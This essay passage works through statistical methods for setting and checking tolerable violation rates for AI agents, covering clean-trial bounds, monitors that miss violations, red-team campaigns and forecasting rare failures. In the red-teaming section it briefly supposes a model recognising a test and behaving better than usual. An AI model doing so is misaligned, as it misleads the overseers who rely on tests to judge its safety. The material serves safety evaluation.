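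There have been serious attempts all the same. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers divided each attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, and first estimated the factors for attackers who made little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity specialists answered for one ransomware scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model answer in the roles of five experts. They repeatedly drew random values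 from each expert's range to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase is far less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase was in places more than ten times the language model's. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too, so four factors that are each 1.8 times too high give a result more than ten times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which factors they dispute.

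*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, which links variables by conditional probabilities, to calculate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a limit that regulators care about. The result could then trigger a pause or an audit. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and new test results or incidents would update the probability. But a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to a new attack and attackers adapting in turn, and experts still have to supply many of its probabilities.

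The workshop paper also notes that most current models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely realistic. For example, an AI that makes attacks more likely to succeed may also attract more attackers. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and there is seldom enough data to check them.

The company in the running example needs a much simpler model than these, since it only has to estimate how often its agent's violations lead to severe harm. It can account for its uncertainty by averaging p across the rows of the earlier table. Suppose it gives the top row a probability of 25%, the middle row 50% and the bottom row 25%. The average is then about 3 in 10,000, three times the middle value, because the highest value of p contributes most of it. The tolerable number of violations falls from 1,000 a year to about 330. Uncertainty about p therefore makes the limit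 stricter, even though the probabilities are symmetric around the middle row.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for stating how much harm is tolerable, besides guarding against wishful thinking in hindsight. Without such a statement, a company may restrict a harmless ability. Limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it will prevent the most harm. A threshold also attaches a consequence to a risk estimate that managers might otherwise not act on. Because a threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can adopt better ones as they become available.

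The main argument against risk thresholds is that they are only as good as the risk estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and some are unforeseen. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that this problem arises whenever the law assigns responsibility for harm, and that regulators can specify which effects count. Since a threshold creates an incentive to estimate low, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that no one assessor controls the overall estimate.

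People also disagree about how much a human life is worth, or how much weight future generations should have. But a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* criticises one developer's framework for having no explicit risk tolerance, and recommends stating a maximum for each kind of risk in terms of probability and severity. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is close to the one incident in ten years assumed for the agent.

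Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly for setting capability thresholds. A company that does this states a tolerable risk, models how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become too high without further safeguards. It then tests each new model's capabilities, which it can measure more reliably than risk. Campos and colleagues add a matching threshold for the safeguards, so that the risk tolerance and the capability together determine how well the safeguards must work. The agent's tolerable violation rate could be one such requirement.

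A sceptic can object that this only moves the uncertainty, because an estimate too unreliable to decide a release is also too unreliable to set a capability threshold. Once the threshold is in the company's policy, readers may also forget how rough the estimate was. The criticism is fair, but the indirect method lets experts make the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, and gives outsiders time to dispute it. Even an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more can rule out a limit that is wrong by a factor of 1,000, though it cannot decide between two limits that differ by a factor of two.

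### Comparing the agent with a human

A company might avoid estimating harm by requiring the agent to be at least as safe as the people who do the work now. The comparison is intuitive, and many employers already have records of human error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related practice among AI developers, who increasingly assess marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new system and the risk under a baseline. Developers use different baselines, including human performance, so their results are hard to compare.

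A threshold based on the human error rate doesn't account for how many actions the agent takes. Suppose employees break the same constraints once in 100,000 actions and the agent matches that rate. At 10 million actions a day, it will commit 36,500 violations a year. If one violation in 10,000 leads to severe harm, there will be 3.65 severe incidents a year, more than 36 times the tolerable number. Parity may be a reasonable standard when the agent replaces people who were already taking 10 million actions a day, since total harm stays the same, but it allows a large increase in harm when most of the agent's actions are additional. Copies of one agent also share their faults, so a mistake that one employee might make occasionally could occur in thousands of places at once.

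Koessler and colleagues want companies to express added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that the choice of baseline can undermine the limit. If each company compares its model with what competitors are about to release, every release adds little risk by comparison, so the companies can all behave recklessly and still stay within their limits. A baseline of existing practice may also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect data on cyberattacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it, and the same could happen to data on office work.

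### Weighing a false pass against a false block

A tolerable violation rate separates safe agents from unsafe ones, but the company never knows the agent's true rate. It still has to decide how sure it must be before it proceeds. A simple decision rule is to advance the agent when:

probability that it is unsafe × cost of a false pass < probability that it is safe × cost of delay

Suppose reviewers conclude after the trial that the agent has a 3% chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe agent would cost $500 million on average, and holding back a safe one would cost $5 million. The expected cost of release is 3% of $500 million, or $15 million, and the expected cost of delay is 97% of $5 million, or $4.85 million. The company should therefore hold the agent back and release it only if the chance that it is unsafe falls below about 1% (5/505), where the two expected costs are equal.

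The answer changes if others bear part of the damage. Suppose only $50 million of it would fall on the company, and the rest on its customers and the public. The company's own expected cost of release is then $1.5 million, and release becomes the profitable choice. Its break-even point rises to about a 9% chance that the agent is unsafe. If that chance is between 1% and 9%, a company that counts only its own costs will release an agent that society would want it to hold back.

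The harm from a false pass also depends on what happens after release. An agent with ten times the tolerable violation rate would cause about one severe incident a year. If the company would notice and withdraw it within a month, the expected damage is about a twelfth of an incident. Good monitoring and an easy rollback can therefore justify a less demanding threshold, at least for agents whose faults show up before they cause the worst harm. The rule also omits a third option, extending the trial, which is worthwhile when another month would take few resources and could change the decision.

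Few regulators have carried out a full analysis of this kind, though Koessler and colleagues name shipping as an exception. Maritime regulators took the ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used companies' revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. The worst harms are just as hard to value in money. The rule therefore works best for a business agent whose failures mostly cost money, and is least helpful for the harms that worry people most.

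### Asking experts and the public

Some of these choices are matters of value, and no calculation can make them. Schuett and colleagues asked experts how thresholds should be justified in their 2024 survey. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI specialists and the rest AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These averages bear on how to choose a number:

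| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
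| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |

The experts strongly agreed that a threshold needs a justification, but did not clearly favour any particular one. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. They supported the British structure, with an unacceptable level (1.25), a broadly acceptable level (0.91) and the ALARP rule in between (0.90). Participants from private companies were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70).

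These results are better evidence of what specialists will accept than of which number is right. About three-fifths of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The researchers didn't directly ask respondents whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are. They also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, one of whom objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

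Expert judgement has known biases too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent, well-publicised failure can lead an expert to overestimate the chance of another. Experts are probably most useful for estimating p, where knowledge of past incidents helps, but they have no special authority over H, the amount of harm that other people should put up with. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want government, academia and civil society to help set such limits, as with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety. The experts in the survey also preferred such panels (1.08) to governments acting alone (−0.42). Newman and colleagues would add a safety margin for uncertainty. A tenfold margin would reduce the agent's limit to 100 violations a year, which is also the right limit if p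 is really 1 in 1,000.

### Why round numbers rarely have a derivation

Thresholds such as zero violations and 95% coverage usually don't come from any of these methods. The formula gives a tolerable rate of zero only if society will tolerate no severe incidents. Zero makes more sense as the number of violations allowed during the trial, provided the company chooses the trial's length to match the rate it has derived.

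In statistics, 95% is a customary confidence level. Requiring a 95% probability that the agent is safe would make sense if a false pass does 19 times as much harm as a delay. In the example above the ratio was 100, so the company needed about 99%. A 95% threshold for interpretability coverage would need a different derivation, which would have to account for how much more often severe harm comes from decisions that the method cannot explain.

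A round number can be a good threshold. Aviation's one in a billion is round because it was calculated from a round target and a round number of failure conditions. An engineer who thinks an aircraft has 300 such conditions knows which figure to change and how that affects the limit. A threshold of "95%" stated without a derivation has no such figure to correct.

A company that has already chosen a round number can still calculate how much harm it allows. For example, if 99.99% of actions must respect the constraints, a system that takes 10 million actions a day is allowed 1,000 violations a day. If one violation in 10,000 leads to severe harm, the rule allows a severe incident about every ten days.

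## What does a period with no violations show?

Once a company has derived a tolerable violation rate, it has to find out whether its agent meets it. A trial may show no violations only because it was short. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers made software tools fail at random at rates they had chosen, so they knew the true rates. At the three lowest rates, all above zero, no tool failed in any of the 90 groups of trials because the researchers had run too few trials for a failure to turn up.

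### The bound for zero violations

Suppose the agent has the same probability p of breaking a constraint on every action, and that its actions are independent. The probability of no violations in n actions is then:

P(no violations) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

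For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. The exact formula is the zero-event case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 (*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, 2026).

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) proves that a rule based on this bound passes an agent at or above the limit at most 5% of the time.

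Some violations are easier to count by the hour. If they occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the bound on λ is about 3/T. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, relate this hourly rate to the per-input probability p. A system that handles K inputs an hour handles n = KT inputs in T hours, so λ = Kp.

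### Why days are the wrong unit

A clean trial of 30 days, or 720 hours, limits violations to about one every ten days at the trial's pace. This holds however much or little the agent did each day. After release the pace changes, and two agents with the same clean month can then have very different records:

| | 10,000 actions a day | 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Clean actions in 30 days | 300,000 | 3,000 |
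| Upper bound per day of trial | 1 in 10 days | 1 in 10 days |
| Upper bound per action | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Violations a day still possible at 10 million actions a day | 100 | 10,000 |

"No violations in 30 days" therefore means nothing until the company states the exposure.

Even the busier agent's clean month is far from enough to show that it meets the tolerable rate of 2.7 violations in 10 million actions, calculated earlier from a limit of one severe incident in ten years. That rate allows 2.7 violations a day after release, and the clean month doesn't rule out 100. The agent needs about 11 million clean actions to bring the upper bound down to the tolerable rate. That would take three years at the trial's pace, though the agent will take that many actions in about 26 hours after release.

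The mix of actions matters as well as their number. If only one action in 100 was risky, meaning it could have broken a constraint, as in the earlier example, then a bound of 1 in 100,000 per action equals a bound of 1 in 1,000 per risky action. The bound per action still holds after release if the share of risky actions stays the same. If customers' work raises that share to one in ten, the bound per action rises to 1 in 10,000.

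### Which agents pass a zero-violation rule

If a rule allows no violations in n actions, an agent with violation rate p passes it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−np), where np is the average number of violations such an agent commits in n actions.

| True violation rate | 30,000 actions (3 days) | 300,000 actions (30 days) | 3 million actions (300 days) | 11 million actions (3 years) |
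|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 97% | 74% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.7% | 97% | 74% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

With a limit of 2.7 in 10 million, a violation rate of one in a million is unsafe and a rate of one in 10 million is safe. The 30-day trial barely separates agents with these two rates, since the unsafe agent passes 74% of the time and the safe one 97%. The trial is much better at catching an agent with a rate of one in 100,000, which passes only 5% of the time.

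Extending the trial to 300 days stops most of the false passes, because the agent with a violation rate of one in a million passes only 5% of the time. But the safe agent fails about one time in four, and in a three-year trial it fails two times in three. The expected number of violations grows with every action and the trial still allows none, so any agent with a true rate above zero will eventually fail. To have a 95% chance of completing 11 million actions without a violation, an agent needs a rate of about one in 200 million, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A rule that allows a few violations in a longer trial blocks fewer safe agents.

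A zero-violation rule also gives developers a reason to test less. A company whose agent breaks a constraint once in a million actions can raise its chance of passing from 74% to 97% by cutting the trial from 30 days to three. If the rule fixes the number of days, the company can get the same result by giving the agent a tenth of the work. Requiring the upper bound to be below the tolerable rate removes this incentive, because no agent can pass a trial with too few actions.

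### Violations that the monitor misses

So far the calculations have assumed that the monitor catches every violation. Suppose it catches only a share r of them. Violations then enter the log at a rate of rp, and a clean log limits rp to 3/n. The bound on the true rate is therefore:

upper bound ≈ 3/(rn)

If the monitor catches half of all violations, the clean month shows that the rate is at most 1 in 50,000, and the company needs six years of clean trial to show that the rate is tolerable. If the monitor catches one in ten, the bound is 1 in 10,000 and the trial takes 30 years.

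The company has to measure r, for instance by planting known violations in the logs. If it plants 50 and the monitor catches them all, the rule of three implies that the monitor may still miss up to about 6% of such violations. Real violations may also be harder to spot than planted ones. An average r can hide a serious gap. If the monitor detects every forbidden deletion but no data leaks, r is zero for leaks, and a clean log gives no bound on them.

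The level of detail in the log also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can err by intervening needlessly in a planned manoeuvre or by failing to intervene when it should. They show that if the log records errors without distinguishing these two kinds, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

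Salako and Muhammad also note that if the car brakes and nobody is hurt, this doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The company faces the same problem when a safeguard stops the agent halfway through a command. Leaving every blocked command out of the count would give the agent credit for avoiding any violations that the safeguard prevented.

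A further correction applies when the agent has broken some constraints but not others. Suppose it has 20 constraints and broke one of them three times in 300,000 actions. The company can't conclude that the rate for each of the other 19 is below 1 in 100,000, because with 20 constraints there are more chances for one to look safe by luck. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a bound of ln(M/0.05)/n that covers all the unbroken constraints at once, where M is the total number of constraints. For 20 constraints this is about 6/n, or 1 in 50,000. They warn against setting M to the number of unbroken constraints, because the company learns that number from the same data. If the agent broke none of its constraints, the correction is unnecessary, because the bound on all violations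 together also limits each kind.

### When violations come in clusters

The agent's 50 actions within a task are not independent, because an agent that misreads its instructions will probably keep misreading them until the task ends. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses the same problem in benchmarks, where many prompts vary a single template. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 actions in a task and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The trial's 300,000 actions then count as about 51,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17,000. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers to model the clustering directly, but under either method clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence.

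Her example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how easily readers can lose track of what is being counted. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that the model had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of the prompts. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response.

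### How far should a clean record shift belief?

An upper bound separates the rates that fit a clean record from those that do not. Kaur asks how much the record should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, that a model is dangerous and does harm at rate p₁, or that it is acceptable and does harm at a lower rate p₀. After n independent trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

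The new odds that the model is dangerous are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ, so they stay the same when Λ is 1. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. A benchmark reaches its ceiling for evidence of safety when it finds no harm.

Her main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Suppose a dangerous model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to half as many. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which should lower a 50% belief that the model is dangerous to about 43%. A single harmful response has a ratio of 1.54, which should raise the same 50% belief to about 61%. One failure is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result. The gap widens as harmful responses get rarer, because the ratio for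 a clean result approaches 1 while the ratio for one failure approaches 2.

For 520 prompts, the two kinds of evidence are equally strong when the dangerous model's rate is 1.33 in 1,000. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger, and at one in 100 it cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

Her comparison is easy to misread, though, because a single failure can also be evidence of safety. This happens if a dangerous model's failure rate would be above about 2.7 in 1,000, because such a model would probably have failed more often. At a rate of one in 100, it would have failed about five times. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a single failure is of danger only if that rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

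The agent's month without violations is about as weak as evidence as the 520 prompts. If an unsafe agent commits one violation per million actions and a safe one commits one per 10 million, 300,000 actions without a violation give a likelihood ratio of 0.76. In the earlier example, reviewers concluded after the trial that the agent had a 3% chance of being unsafe. On these assumptions, they must have put the chance at about 4% before the trial, so nearly all their confidence came from something other than the trial. One violation would have given a ratio of 7.6, enough to raise a 50% belief that the agent is unsafe to 88%.

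Kaur calculates that if a false pass is 100 times as bad as a delay, as in the earlier example, someone who starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If the acceptable model causes harm half as often as the dangerous one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the dangerous rate is one in 100, and 92,097 when it is one in 10,000. For the agent, it would take about 5.1 million clean actions, or 17 months.

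Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. Even 100,000 independent prompts without a violation cannot halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, assuming the same two-to-one ratio of rates. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, also find that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to establish the limits on success rate that their policy claims implied. They treat the claim that a model lacks an ability as a hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a limit, runs independent trials, and checks whether the number of successes rules out a true rate at or above that limit. This test needs only one rate, whereas Kaur's method needs two, plus prior odds. Her standard is also harder to meet. When the acceptable model is half as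 harmful as the dangerous one, cutting the odds of danger by a factor of 20 takes about twice as many clean trials as bringing a 95% upper bound down to the dangerous rate.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which lets evaluators stop as soon as they have enough evidence. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* sets out the standard version, in which each clean trial adds a little evidence of safety and each failure takes away a lot. If the test compares the agent's limit with a rate ten times lower, one violation cancels the evidence from about 9.3 million clean actions.

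Sequential testing cannot reduce the 11 million clean actions that the agent needs. Any rule that passes an agent after n clean actions will pass an agent whose violation rate p is exactly at the limit with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 11 million. Sequential testing saves actions relative to fixed-length tests that allow a few failures.

An upper bound on the rate of violations is also weaker than an upper bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. The statistics are consistent with this because they cover only the prompts and methods the evaluators used, and a more skilful user might elicit violations far more often.

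### Adding what the company knew before the trial

A 95% upper bound does not mean that the agent's violation rate has a 95% chance of being below it. To claim that, the company has to assign probabilities to the possible violation rates before the trial and then update them with Bayes' theorem. Few people could justify a complete set of these starting probabilities, and after a trial with no violations the result depends heavily on them.

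Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, require only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. They consider every set of prior probabilities that fits this belief and use the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. For a clean record, this worst case puts 90% of the probability exactly on the goal and the other 10% just above the limit, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. If θ is the prior confidence, g the goal and b the limit, then:

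confidence after n clean trials = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

They compare their results with a well-known RAND Corporation study, which calculated that self-driving cars need 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The RAND figure is the rule of three applied to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same formulas apply to the agent:

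| Belief before the test | Miles without a fatality | Clean actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None used (rule of three) | 275 million | 11 million (3 years) |
| 90% confident that the system is 100 times better than the limit | 69 million | 2.8 million (9 months) |
| 10% confident of the same | 476 million | 19 million (5 years) |

A strong prior belief therefore saves more than two years of trial, and a weak one adds more than two. But the company has to justify the 90%. In cars, Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. A permission system that blocks forbidden commands could serve the same purpose for the agent. It is much harder to see what could justify 90% confidence that the language model itself will not issue those commands.

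A long run of successful tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and who wants to establish that it fails at most once in 10,000. Confidence rises with every success if the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, but it rises at first and later falls if the assessor allows even a small chance that failures cluster.

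This happens because a system that fails once in 100,000 uses should eventually fail. If it has not failed after millions of tests, other explanations become more likely, such as tests that were too easy or a checking procedure that missed the failures. In some of these cases, a few isolated failures would have left the assessor more confident than none. Confidence does not collapse this way if the software might be free of faults. If someone is 70% confident that it has no faults and gives a 10% chance to clustering, their confidence would level off at about 87.5%. Fault-free software is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system, but Salako and Zhao do not expect it in self-driving systems, and it is no more plausible for an agent built on a language model.

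The company may care more about what will happen on the first day after release than about the underlying rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a given future period. In a simpler calculation, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the trial, the probability that the next m actions will be clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After the clean month, the agent has a 50% chance of another 300,000 clean actions, but only a 3% chance of completing the 10 million actions of its first day without a violation. This is a reason to increase exposure in steps instead of a thousandfold at once.

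### The classic limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. Even a test that long would leave large probabilities of both rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one.

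Repairing the software during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of improvement to data from a real program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and testers need another long run without failures to be highly confident that it has not. A company that retrains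 its agent after a violation therefore cannot simply add together the violation-free days from before and after the retraining.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 lists how many uses or hours without failure would qualify existing software for a given level of integrity, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

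AI agents have an advantage over flight computers because a company can run many copies at once. A thousand copies at the trial's pace would take 11 million actions in little more than a day. Butler and Finelli similarly calculated that testers could demonstrate extreme reliability in 16 days for a system that handled one input a month but could be tested on each in a tenth of a second. They also pointed out that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. If a person needed one minute to check each of the agent's actions, checking 11 million would take about 100 years of full-time work. An automated monitor is faster, but the company then has to know what share of violations the monitor misses. The copies also need enough varied, realistic work to fill 11 million actions, because a thousand copies doing the same task provide little independent evidence.

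### Testing where violations are likely

A company can also look for violations instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. Kaur shows how much testing this can save. Suppose a team of attackers would get a harmful result from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, that one failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two percentages. If a second team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns by that team would provide less evidence than one by the first.

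These savings have conditions. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because they choose each prompt based on the last answer. The company also has to measure the 90% on a model it knows is unsafe. If the model being tested recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the 90% is too high, and the attackers' failure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

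A successful attack does not reveal how often violations will happen in ordinary use. Importance sampling can estimate that. Testers deliberately create risky situations more often than they occur normally, then give each result a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in normal use / probability of the situation in the test

Suppose nearly all the agent's violations happen when it deletes files on ambiguous instructions, and these deletions make up one in 1,000 of its actions in normal use. The company runs 20,000 test actions, half of which are ambiguous deletions. Each violation among these deletions has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the company finds ten, the estimated rate in normal use is 10 × 0.002/20,000, or one in a million. An ordinary 30-day trial would usually have missed this agent's violations.

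DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a fuller version for machines such as drones and autonomous ships. Testers fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to predict where safe behaviour turns into failure, and concentrate new tests there. They still draw part of the sample from normal operation in case the model is wrong. They then use the weighted results to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in normal use. In case studies of a car's cruise control and a small drone, this method produced tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

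The bound holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the testers described normal operation correctly. The agent example also assumes that violations are very rare outside ambiguous deletions. The other 10,000 test actions cannot establish this, because even if none were violations, the upper limit on the rate for such actions would be 3 in 10,000. The company needs another reason to believe it, such as a permission system that makes violations impossible in the other 999 actions out of 1,000. It also needs to know how often customers will give the agent ambiguous instructions to delete files. If they do so ten times as often as the company assumed, the true violation rate will be ten times the estimate.

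## Does a pass at one stage predict behaviour at the next?

A violation rate measured in one stage applies to the next only if the conditions it was measured under stay the same, and advancement usually changes several of them. The system takes many more actions, often with wider permissions and on different tasks. Its developers may update it, and it may have different clues about whether it is being tested.

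### More actions

In the running example, the clean trial puts an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the agent's violation rate, which still allows 100 violations a day at 10 million actions a day. This bound remains valid if only the scale changes, but the agent will meet situations too rare to have come up in the trial. A situation that arises once in a million actions has a 26% chance of appearing among the trial's 300,000, and will arise about ten times a day after release. If the agent always breaks a constraint in that situation, the trial will probably miss it.

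Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for early signs of such failures in a small sample. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model misbehaves when it answers that prompt. An ordinary test runs each prompt once and records whether the model misbehaved, so if two prompts both produce harmless answers, it cannot show that one has an elicitation probability of one in 100 and the other one in a billion.

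The forecast depends on a regularity among the worst prompts. For a prompt with elicitation probability p, the researchers define a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

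Suppose the company tests the agent repeatedly in each of 1,000 situations. In the worst of them the agent commits a violation one time in 1,000, and in the tenth worst one time in 10,000. The tenth worst of 1,000 stands in for the worst of 100. Between the two, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. A simplified forecast from these two points alone is:

| Number of situations | −ln p in the worst one | Probability of a violation in the worst one |
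|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.9 | 1 in 18 |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large, although many of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts.

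The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those after release, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model. The result can also vary with which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in scale, and the agent will reach a thousand times the trial's total in its first month after release.

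In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked a different kind of forecast against real use. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases and were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

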